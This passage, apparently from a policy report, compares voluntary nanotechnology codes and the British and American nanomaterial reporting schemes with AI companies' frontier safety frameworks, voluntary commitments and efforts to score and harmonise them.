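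Nobody checked whether anyone followed the Foresight Guidelines, and compliance with the rules on replicators could not be checked because the machines did not exist. The Foresight Institute was still revising the text in 2006. By then it had also joined work on more ordinary problems. According to its *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, it had taken part since July 2005 in an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee on nanotechnology's terminology, measurement, safety and materials.

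### DuPont and Environmental Defense

In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the American campaign group Environmental Defense published the Nano Risk Framework, a procedure for companies that make or use nanomaterials. It has six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended uses.
2. Gather what is known about its properties, its hazards and people's exposure to it, from manufacture to disposal.
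3. Evaluate the risks, making cautious assumptions where data are missing.
4. Choose ways to manage them.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, and record the reasons.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

DuPont tried the procedure on three materials. One was a fine iron powder that can clean polluted groundwater. DuPont decided not to use it at its own sites until it knew more about what the iron turned into underground. This is a rare case of a company holding back under its own voluntary code. However, cleaning groundwater was not a large part of DuPont's business, so the decision probably cost it little.

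Any company could use the framework, and each judged its own results. A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups had rejected the draft that April, arguing that a voluntary scheme would delay regulation. ISO based a technical report on the framework in 2011, and that report is also voluntary.

### Britain's Responsible NanoCode

The Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment and the Nanotechnology Industries Association began work on a British code in 2006. A working group of companies, campaigners, academics and a trade union helped draft it. The code, published in 2008, set out seven principles for companies. A board should take responsibility for how its company handles nanotechnology, protect workers and the public, consider wider social effects, consult the people affected, involve suppliers and customers, and report openly.

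Investors could have put some pressure on companies to follow these principles, since shareholders can question directors, vote against them or sell their shares. The founders planned to measure companies' conduct against the code, but no regular public ranking followed, so investors could not easily tell which of the companies that endorsed the principles also followed them.

### The European Commission's code for research

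The European Commission adopted its code in February 2008 as a recommendation to member states. The text, reprinted in the Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009), has seven principles: meaning (research should be comprehensible and serve the public), sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability.

Some of the guidelines under these principles were specific. Funders were to ask for a risk assessment with every research proposal. They were not to pay for work that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, such as making artificial viruses that might cause disease. Researchers were to avoid putting nano-objects into food, toys, cosmetics or the human body until studies of long-term safety were available.

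To enforce the code, the Commission also recommended that member states use the principles to set criteria for research funding and to audit public bodies, and that they report every year on what they had done. But it left the criteria for measuring compliance to be agreed later. When ministers from the member states discussed the code that September, they invited governments and others only to "take note" of it, and asked the Commission to review it by February 2010.

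In a foreword, a Commission official wrote that the code was very likely the most advanced model for governing nanotechnology. By September 2010, Mantovani and colleagues had found that national initiatives in the most active countries followed many of its principles, but that governments and organisations generally had not adopted or recommended the code itself. The Netherlands was planning to make compliance a condition of funding.

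| Code | Main demand | Who took part | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Guidelines, from 1999 | Design machines that cannot reproduce out of control | A workshop of 12, then later commenters | Nobody | Still in draft in 2006, for machines that did not exist |
| Nano Risk Framework, 2007 | Assess each material and use in six steps | DuPont and any other company that chose to | The company itself | ISO based a voluntary report on it |
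| Responsible NanoCode, 2008 | Seven principles for companies | A mixed working group | Nobody regularly | No regular public ranking |
| European code, 2008 | Seven principles, risk assessments and limits on some research | Formally, only the Dutch government by late 2010 | Member states, by criteria still to be agreed | Wide approval, little adoption |

### The survey of the European code

The EU paid for a project, also called NanoCode but separate from the British code, to assess how well its own code was working. *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda, 2011) reports the project's survey of 304 people, carried out between August and October 2010. Most lived in one of seven EU countries, Switzerland, Argentina or South Africa. Of those who gave their occupation, 140 worked in research, 35 in business,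 30 in public institutions and 18 in civil society groups.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had heard of the code before the survey | 156 of 298 (52%) |
| Thought it a suitable way to carry out its principles | 178 of 237 (75%) |
| Said their organisation had adopted it | 25 of 118 (21%) |
| Knew of government measures to encourage it | 20% of 246 |
| Had heard directly from the EU about the debate on it | 15% of 235 |

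The survey probably overstates how well known the code was. The organisers looked for people who helped to plan, fund, manage or regulate research, who should have been more likely than most to know about it. In France, where 116 of about 1,000 people invited replied, many respondents were ordinary scientists. Only about 30 per cent of them had heard of the code. In the other countries with a lot of nanotechnology research, 58 of 69 had. Some of those who had heard of the code said they had never read it.

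The adoption figure is also probably too high, because most participants skipped the question. If none of those participants' organisations had adopted the code, the true share was 25 out of 304, or about 8 per cent. Of the 92 people who answered a question about their government, 41 per cent thought it had adopted the code, but only the Dutch government had.

Researchers rarely objected to the code's principles. More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed with each of the seven except accountability, which made researchers answerable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. Seventeen per cent rejected it. In interviews with 118 people and focus groups with another 35, participants in several countries raised the same objection. One asked whether Einstein should answer for the bombing of Hiroshima. The German and French words for "accountability" also suggest legal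 liability, and German participants wanted the word changed before they would discuss adopting the code.

These complaints were reasonable, since a physicist cannot foresee every use of a discovery. Still, respondents agreed most readily with principles such as excellence, which few scientists would oppose, and least readily with the one that might be used against them. The survey's approval ratings are therefore poor evidence of what researchers would have accepted in practice.

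Other interviewees disagreed about what the code should cover. Some wanted precise rules for particular materials, such as loose particles that people might inhale. Others thought its principles were so general that they should apply to all science. Many organisations already had their own rules, and 61 per cent of the 146 people who answered said they used another code or guideline. Some of these organisations may have been doing much of what the Commission wanted without adopting its text.

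Officials had done little to promote the code. Interviewees in Britain and Spain explained that governments had been reorganising and key people had changed jobs. One survey respondent suspected a government might stay silent because encouraging a special code would imply that nanotechnology was dangerous.

Of the respondents, 58 per cent thought voluntary codes needed "teeth", including 22 of the 33 from business. Respondents' suggestions ranged from naming organisations that broke the code to cutting their research money or making compliance a legal duty. The British group preferred rewards to penalties. Grobe and colleagues warned that a code with serious penalties would no longer be voluntary, but also that people might see this one as a "paper tiger" without prompt decisions about its future.

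### Whether the codes helped

Bowman and Hodge (2009), in *Counting on codes*, assessed five nanotechnology codes and found that they lacked explicit standards an independent monitor could apply and had no penalties for poor compliance. Penalties are harder to add without explicit standards, because nobody can fairly punish a company for breaking a rule that does not specify what it must do.

Bowman and Hodge nevertheless thought that codes could be powerful where the science was uncertain and governments regulated alongside industry. They expected the codes to become a "first cut" of a new system for governing nanotechnology. Some 64 per cent of survey respondents similarly saw voluntary codes as a preliminary framework before binding rules, and 75 per cent thought they could encourage discussion between the groups involved.

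Some evidence suggests that useful habits began early. In the NanoCode survey, 48 per cent of respondents said their organisation required a risk assessment plan before funding a project, much as the European code recommended. About 40 per cent reported measures to reduce exposure. The survey does not establish that the code caused either practice, and low awareness of the code suggests that general laboratory safety rules and organisations' own guidelines account for much of both. The evidence that the Nano Risk Framework had an influence is stronger, because ISO's committee used it directly.

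The codes' influence on law is harder to trace. In 2009 the EU revised its law on cosmetics, requiring companies to label nanomaterials and to notify the Commission of many of them before sale. The 2008 code had instead asked researchers to avoid such products until long-term safety studies existed. Several governments also set up reporting schemes and, later, mandatory registers. The codes may have made officials more familiar with the risks, but these laws did not simply make the codes' provisions binding.

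Critics feared that codes would delay new laws, and one survey respondent called them a possible "cover for delay". It is also difficult to establish whether they did, because officials in 2008 believed that existing laws covered the risks in principle, so they might have waited even without a code.

### The Guidelines on Friendly AI

In 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, issued Guidelines on Friendly AI. "Friendly" meant that an AI system able to make and pursue plans in the real world would benefit people and not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length work by a researcher at the institute, explains the reasoning behind the Guidelines.

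The Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute had close links. Drexler endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, writing that the Singularity Institute was starting to fill one of the largest gaps in what people knew about the future. A notice on Foresight's website, *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate and announced plans to discuss a draft at a Foresight meeting. Both groups were also writing rules for machines that did not yet exist. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001), Yudkowsky acknowledged that the Singularity Institute had written no code for an AI system and was still seeking money to start.

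*Creating Friendly AI* mentions the Foresight Guidelines as a contrast, and nothing above shows that they were the template for the AI guidelines. Yudkowsky cited the rule about encrypted blueprints and observed that an outsider could check fairly easily whether it was followed. Some features of a Friendly AI design would be harder to check, and others might be impossible. For example, an inspector could not readily establish whether programmers had fooled themselves about their reasons for what they told the system.

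Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, or code in well-separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would produce code that looked modular but probably wasn't, which is an example of isomorphic mimicry. Yudkowsky therefore preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject, and expected Congress to adopt unworkable rules if asked to act. He also thought the most advanced projects would probably have the best researchers, who were the most likely to get safety right.

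The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed, and in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) he called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. He expected rich companies and governments to own the most powerful systems and to give them their owners' aims, such as profit or military power, whatever individual researchers wanted. He argued that only a public movement could secure regulation, including an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He also objected that the Guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so an organisation could interpret them to suit itself. Bowman and Hodge later found a similar lack of explicit standards in the nanotechnology codes.

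In a reply the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that the Guidelines were never meant to make programmers do anything against their will. In his view, the main danger was that someone would build a powerful AI without understanding it and accidentally cause a disaster. He argued that no list of rules could yet make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the list themselves. He also doubted that government staff could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it.

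Each of them was partly right. Large companies did come to build the most powerful AI systems, and competition between them has shaped their safety policies, as when Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause. Anthropic also could not always tell whether its own model had crossed a capability threshold, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about checking. But the difficulty of inspection is a weak reason to rely on researchers' goodwill, because colleagues who apply informal pressure also need to know what a project is doing.

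### Nanotechnology's lessons for AI

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University drew lessons for AI from this history in *Navigating advanced technology transitions* (2023). They credited people in nanotechnology with bringing scientists, social scientists, companies, officials and campaigners together early to discuss the risks. They worried that a much narrower group of technologists was dominating the discussion of AI, and urged developers to involve a wider range of people and expertise.

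The history of the codes only partly supports this advice. Environmental Defense helped DuPont produce a usable procedure, and ISO took it up. A campaigner or toxicologist can point out a hazard that an engineer has missed, and the same should be true of AI. But even in nanotechnology, the discussion reached fewer people than its organisers hoped. Two years after the European code appeared, about half of the specialists surveyed had never heard of it, and only 15 per cent of those who answered had heard from the EU about the debate.

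Wide participation did not give the codes an enforcement mechanism either. A varied group drafted Britain's code and the European one followed a public consultation, but neither came with an inspector or a penalty. AI companies already know about their own safety frameworks, so they need publicity less than the nanotechnology researchers did. They have a greater need for someone who can check their claims and penalize breaches. The Dutch plan to tie research money to the European code came closest to providing this. The Foresight Institute had overlooked that funding mechanism when it took the NIH Guidelines as its precedent.

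## Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials in Britain and the United States

The nanotechnology codes asked organisations to act responsibly, which is hard to measure. Between 2006 and 2009 the British and American governments ran voluntary schemes that asked companies and laboratories to report information about the nanomaterials they made or used, and these reports were easier to count. Officials could not rely only on what they knew about the same substances in larger pieces. According to GAO, gold does not readily react with other chemicals but can be highly reactive as a nanoparticle.

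### Thirteen submissions in Britain

Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) launched its scheme in September 2006 as a two-year trial. It invited manufacturers, importers, users and researchers to send existing data on any "free" nanomaterial, meaning one not embedded in a solid. The scheme set no minimum quantity, and participants could leave parts of the long form blank. Defra promised to keep their data confidential unless they agreed otherwise, and to publish only a general update every quarter.

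Defra (2006) had consulted on the plan that spring. Some respondents wanted mandatory reporting from the start, but Defra replied that it lacked the evidence to justify this. This reasoning was partly circular, because the scheme and government research were meant to supply that evidence. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) warned that voluntary data might be unrepresentative, and advised the government to make the scheme mandatory without delay if few organisations took part.

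Britain's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials drew few submissions. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported six by April 2007, when Defra believed that more were on the way. The total reached nine and then stopped rising. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported no new submissions between September and December 2007, and Defra decided to clarify its guidance and write to companies and researchers again. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported another quarter without submissions. Defra then helped pay for a telephone survey, during which it would offer advice or a site visit to anyone who wanted to submit data.

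| Date | From industry | From academia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| May 2008 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| August 2008 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Final count | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The UK Government (2009) confirmed the final total of 13 submissions, and the split comes from Auplat's *Nanotechnology policy making* (2013). The offers of personal help may have prompted some of the last four submissions, but the numbers are too small to tell. Fifteen companies and trade associations had replied to the 2006 consultation, so more companies and trade associations commented on the scheme than submitted data to it.

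### The American programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its own scheme in January 2008. The launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), set out two tiers. In the basic tier, companies would report what they already knew about each material, including its hazards, its uses and the precautions they took, preferably within six months. In the in-depth tier, they would plan new tests with EPA and sponsor them.

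EPA estimated that a basic response would take one person about 154 hours, or nearly four weeks, and that an in-depth response would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year. To find volunteers, it contacted over 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff presented at more than 30 meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results, shown here beside the numbers EPA had expected.

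| | Expected | By the July 2008 deadline | By 8 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and associations in the basic tier | 180 | 16 | 29 |
| Materials reported in the basic tier | 240 | 91 | 123 |
| Companies in the in-depth tier | 15 | 1 | 4 |

EPA expected 240 responses and wanted a separate report on each material, so the numbers of responses and reports are roughly comparable. By December it had received about half the reports it expected, from about a sixth of the companies. The four firms in the in-depth tier all worked with carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. DuPont, which had helped to write the Nano Risk Framework, took part in the basic tier, but neither it nor BASF, Dow or General Electric joined the in-depth tier.

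EPA closed the programme in December 2009 because of the limited response, according to its Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011). Seven more companies had promised to report, and the programme had been due to run for another year.

### Estimating what was missing

Nobody had a complete list of the nanomaterials on the American market, so EPA built an estimate from two databases. EPA distinguished between materials and chemicals. For example, titanium dioxide particles 10 and 20 nanometres wide, with the same crystal structure, are two materials but one chemical.

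1. EPA took 2,084 entries from a catalogue kept by the website Nanowerk. It removed those outside the programme's scope and those that American law treated as new chemicals, such as carbon nanotubes. This left 1,332 materials made from 199 chemicals.
2. It counted a chemical as commercial if the catalogue listed at least five commercial forms of it, because suppliers often made the rarer ones to order for research. About 55 chemicals passed.
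3. It took 606 consumer products from an inventory at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and worked out the likely nanomaterial in 467 of them. Here, one product was enough for a chemical to count as commercial, and 48 chemicals did.
4. It combined both lists with the companies' submissions and removed duplicates. The result was 234 chemicals, 91 of them probably in commercial use.

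These figures could be too high or too low. Nanowerk did not check suppliers' descriptions or regularly confirm that materials were still available, and its catalogue left out some groups entirely, such as nanoclays. The Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims, so its inventory could include a product that contained no nanomaterial and miss one whose maker had not disclosed its use of nanomaterials. Both databases also included foreign goods, and cosmetics and pesticides that the programme did not cover. EPA described its threshold of five forms as a starting point for discussion.

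### Success or failure

EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". The agency had learned what kinds of nanomaterial companies were making and how they protected their workers. Companies had reported 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing programme had chosen as representative. The submissions also helped EPA find several firms that had not given it the required notice of new chemicals.

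The same report contains most of the evidence against this verdict. EPA acknowledged that companies had apparently not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials on the market, and that many submissions had no data on hazards or exposure. It also inferred from the response to the in-depth tier that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that had worked with DuPont on the Nano Risk Framework, thought the programme had failed. *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (EDF, 2009) accused EPA of wasting precious time. EDF scientist Richard Denison, who had served on the committee that advised EPA on nanomaterials, added in *Nano Confessions* that a diverse group of advisers had urged EPA more than three years earlier to prepare mandatory rules as a backstop.

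EPA and EDF sometimes seem to disagree about the numbers because they counted different things:

| Counted | Reported | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials on the market | 123 | More than 1,800 | Under 7% |
| Chemicals in research or commercial use | 34 | 234 | 15% |
| Chemicals in commercial use | 28 | 91 | 31% |

EDF included chemicals still in research when it said that companies had reported only a seventh of the total. EPA counted only commercial chemicals when it wrote that nearly two-thirds had not been reported. The first row is the least reliable, because many of the 123 reported materials existed only for research and the total comes from unchecked databases. But even if the true total was half the one given, companies had reported less than 14 per cent of it.

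EPA and EDF judged the programme by different standards. EPA compared what it knew with what it had known a year earlier, while EDF asked whether EPA had enough information to judge safety. EDF's test seems fairer, because EPA had promised in the launch notice to encourage the development of new test data needed for future regulation. EPA also did not mention in its conclusions that it had expected 240 responses.

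EPA also could not tell how complete the submissions were. A company might have reported all its materials or only the ones that looked safest, and it might have left out an unfavourable study. EDF had predicted this problem. Defra had tried to reduce it by asking participants to indicate when they held data they did not want to disclose, which could help identify gaps in a submitted form but not materials that companies had not reported at all. The same problem affects any unaudited report that a company makes about itself, including AI companies' reports on their own models.

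### Why firms stayed away

Evidence about companies' reasons is limited, and some of it is indirect. British companies told Defra that they were unsure what the scheme covered, lacked the staff or money to take part, and worried about confidentiality. The American programme's estimate of 154 hours for each material helps explain the complaint about staff and money. Large chemical companies have specialists who fill in such forms, but many nanotechnology companies were small and had little experience of chemicals law.

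Confidentiality is probably only part of the explanation. EPA let companies mark commercial information as secret, and two participants kept their names off the public list. Companies used this protection so widely that EDF complained about how little the public could see. Firms may still have doubted that officials would keep their secrets, or feared that a competitor could learn something from a general summary.

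Companies also had reason to fear the consequences of reporting. Some had asked EPA to waive penalties for participants who discovered that they should have notified it about a new chemical, and others wanted participants to be exempt from later reporting rules. EPA refused to exempt anyone, and said it would tell a company if its data revealed a legal duty that it had missed. The refusal was defensible, since an amnesty would have rewarded firms for breaking the law, but it meant that companies risked trouble by volunteering when they faced no penalty for saying nothing.

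In return, EPA offered feedback and a mention on its website. It also warned that the response in the first six months would influence whether it used its mandatory powers. WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), a law firm's advice to companies, argued that the industry shared an interest in the programme's success because good data could lead to more sensible rules. However, each company would get those rules whether or not it had spent 154 hours completing the form. EPA's threat also applied to the whole industry, so it gave any one company little reason to act.

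### What mandatory reporting produced

EPA was already running a compulsory scheme for some nanomaterials. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, a company must notify EPA before selling a chemical that is not on the official inventory. The law did not treat a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new, so this requirement did not cover most nanomaterials. EPA received more than 50 notices for nanomaterials between January 2005 and late 2008, fewer than the 123 materials that companies reported voluntarily in under a year. But when EPA received a notice, it could restrict the material's uses, require gloves and respirators, or order tests.

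France made annual reporting compulsory from 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare what it is, how much they handled and what it is for, or risk a fine. In the first year the French authorities received about 3,400 declarations, covering roughly 500,000 tonnes. Britain, whose economy is about the same size, had received 13 submissions in two years under its voluntary scheme.

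The gap is so wide that mandatory reporting must explain much of it, though the two counts are not equivalent. A French manufacturer and each of its distributors may all declare the same material. Most of the tonnage also came from powders that industry had used for decades, such as carbon black and silica. Still, the register gave officials a reasonable idea of how much of each material was in circulation, which the voluntary schemes had not done. Researchers later used its figures for 188 materials to study how nanomaterials reach the environment. French companies have to supply hazard data only if the authorities ask, so the register is a better guide to quantities than to safety.

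The American rule of 2017 had a similar limit. According to InterNano, it required companies to report once on nanomaterials already in commerce, giving their identity, quantity, production methods, uses, likely exposure and any available safety data. EPA had requested much the same information in the basic tier, but the rule made reporting it a legal duty. The rule exempted small manufacturers and did not order new tests, so it did not replace the in-depth tier.

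The EU chemicals law REACH puts more of the burden of proof on companies, which must register a chemical and supply safety data if they make or import more than a tonne of it a year. Since January 2020, they have also had to describe the nanoscale forms of each chemical and give safety information specific to those forms. The one-tonne threshold remains, although the UK Government recognised in 2009 that it was poorly suited to materials that companies often make in small amounts.

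Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee that officials will use the data well. In 2011, the EPA Office of Inspector General warned that EPA's offices had no formal process for sharing the information a mandatory rule might produce. EPA would still depend on industry for that information, and one official estimated that up to 90 per cent of notices about new chemicals contained confidentiality claims, which made outside review harder.

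### The schemes as a first step

Defenders of the two schemes can argue that they were meant to be temporary. EPA's advisers had described a voluntary programme as an important early step, and Defra wanted evidence before choosing any controls. This defence has some merit, because a government that does not know what companies are making will struggle to write a good reporting rule. EPA learned which questions companies could answer, and by January 2009 it was considering mandatory reporting and testing.

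In June 2010 EPA still intended to issue new rules by the end of that year, according to Technology Law Source's *GAO provides recommendations regarding EPA's effort to regulate nanomaterials* (2010). At the end of 2011 its proposals were waiting for approval from the White House budget office, and the reporting rule did not appear until 2017. The voluntary programme caused only part of this delay. EPA spent about four and a half years on the programme, from the first public meeting in June 2005 to its closure, and then needed another seven to complete the rule. If it had drafted the rule alongside the programme, as its advisers recommended, it could have started the slow approval process much sooner.

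Voluntary reporting is harder to defend in Britain's case. A royal commission on pollution recommended mandatory reporting, but in June 2009 the government was leaning towards a revised voluntary scheme, which it hoped would prepare companies for future EU rules without adding to their burdens. It said it would reconsider a mandatory scheme if industry did not respond, though industry had already had two years to do so. Britain never set up a mandatory register.

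Either government could have announced at the start how many responses it needed, and by what date, to avoid imposing a mandatory scheme. EPA's launch notice even included a suitable number, 240 responses, but EPA used it only to estimate the paperwork.

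## How AI safety frameworks spread between companies and into law

Britain and the United States struggled to persuade companies to describe their nanomaterials voluntarily. AI companies have been more willing to make voluntary safety commitments, at least in writing. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since put the same basic elements into law or official guidance. Anthropic had taken the layout of its framework from biology laboratories, so the spread of these elements was a second round of copying, this time from an AI company's policy.

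### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic adopted one that year, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs early that month, just in time for the summit.

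By late 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that did not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul commitments had no penalties for companies that missed the deadline.

### What the companies copied

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

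| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Protection for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

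The two least common elements are among those most likely to delay or block a new model. A company that tests its models thoroughly is more likely to find a dangerous ability, and one that has promised to halt development must then act on that finding. Cost doesn't explain the whole pattern, because 11 companies promised to secure their model weights, which is expensive. METR also counted stated intentions, so the table can include both vague sentences and detailed procedures.

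The companies adapted Anthropic's policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the idea of thresholds but dropped the biosafety labels. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, wrote mainly about harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

### Thresholds that do not match

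A threshold determines when a company must strengthen its safeguards, so differences in wording can have large effects. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared how three leading developers define a dangerous ability to help with cyberattacks:

| Company | Threshold | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None; it dropped the category in February 2026 without ever having set an exact threshold | Nothing |
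| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale" | Expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks from a general instruction | What the model can do |

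The same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if it could automate attacks but was unlikely to add much to the damage criminals already do. Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into a common unit, the expected harm per year:

Expected harm = number of attempted attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

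Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, an increase of $125 million. An auditor would add up the increases for every kind of attack, adjust for how widely the company releases the model, and compare the total with an agreed limit.

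Nobody can yet set these numbers with much confidence. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative, and they start from an estimate of current cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons. They had more success with automated AI research, where a limit based on the rate of AI progress could fit all three companies' wording.

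They also worry about a race to the bottom. If outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company can choose a weak one and still claim to have made much the same promise as its rivals. Those rivals will then be under pressure to weaken their own thresholds. American biologists had less room to set weak standards in 1976, because NIH graded everyone's experiments on one scale.

### Learning or emulation

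The companies that followed Anthropic had very little evidence of whether its policy worked. The policy was eight months old when the 16 companies made their promises in Seoul. Anthropic did not review its first year until that October, and the review dealt largely with whether it had followed its own rules. A company cannot easily show that it has prevented a catastrophe, so later adopters had nothing like the infection rates that English hospitals could study before copying Michigan.

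METR quotes passages on capability thresholds from nine frameworks, and none cites evidence that an earlier framework reduced risk. This is weak evidence that companies did not learn from the results of earlier frameworks, since they seldom explain in a policy where they got their ideas.

The timing is clearer evidence of government pressure. Most of the companies published their frameworks only after promising governments that they would, and several waited until the deadline. The pressure was much milder than the coercion Shipan and Volden describe, because the governments could embarrass a company but not punish it. Companies probably also wanted to match their peers, which would be emulation.

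The companies may still have learned from one another about how to write and carry out a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publishes technical reports on the subject. This kind of learning can improve a policy, but it doesn't establish that the policy makes anyone safer.

### Other companies after Anthropic's retreat

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy its weaker promises. By July, its two closest rivals had shown little sign of doing so. Anterola and colleagues were still working from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Smaller developers may have behaved differently, and five months is a short time to rewrite a policy.

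Some companies had weakened their frameworks earlier. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. They also found that companies often gave no clear reason for such changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or is avoiding an inconvenient promise.

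OpenAI also took rivals' conduct into account before Anthropic did. Its 2025 framework considered "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to reason this way except in an extreme emergency. By 2026 it had moved closer to its competitors on this point, so the companies may have copied each other.

### Scoring the White House commitments

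*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how well companies keep voluntary promises. It scores the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

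The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66 per cent, and no other company exceeded 54 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. That average probably understates their security, because companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret and some signatories largely did not develop models. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated audio and images, overstates performance because many companies got full marks for not making models that generate them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

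On the individual indicators, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues found no company that supported public education about the technology in the way the commitments described. Some promises were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to score them generously. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

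The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did, because companies might have tested their models and published the results anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did to meet each promise and whether they would have done it without the promise.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, asked instead how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They adapted 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, and scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The final column of the table gives the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any framework.

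| Area | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 per cent. The large gap in governance is surprising because other industries have used ordinary corporate arrangements, such as risk committees, for decades. Companies had copied the general idea of accountability without naming the people who would provide it. METR found some form of oversight in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of them zero for internal audit and eight zero for a senior executive responsible for risk.

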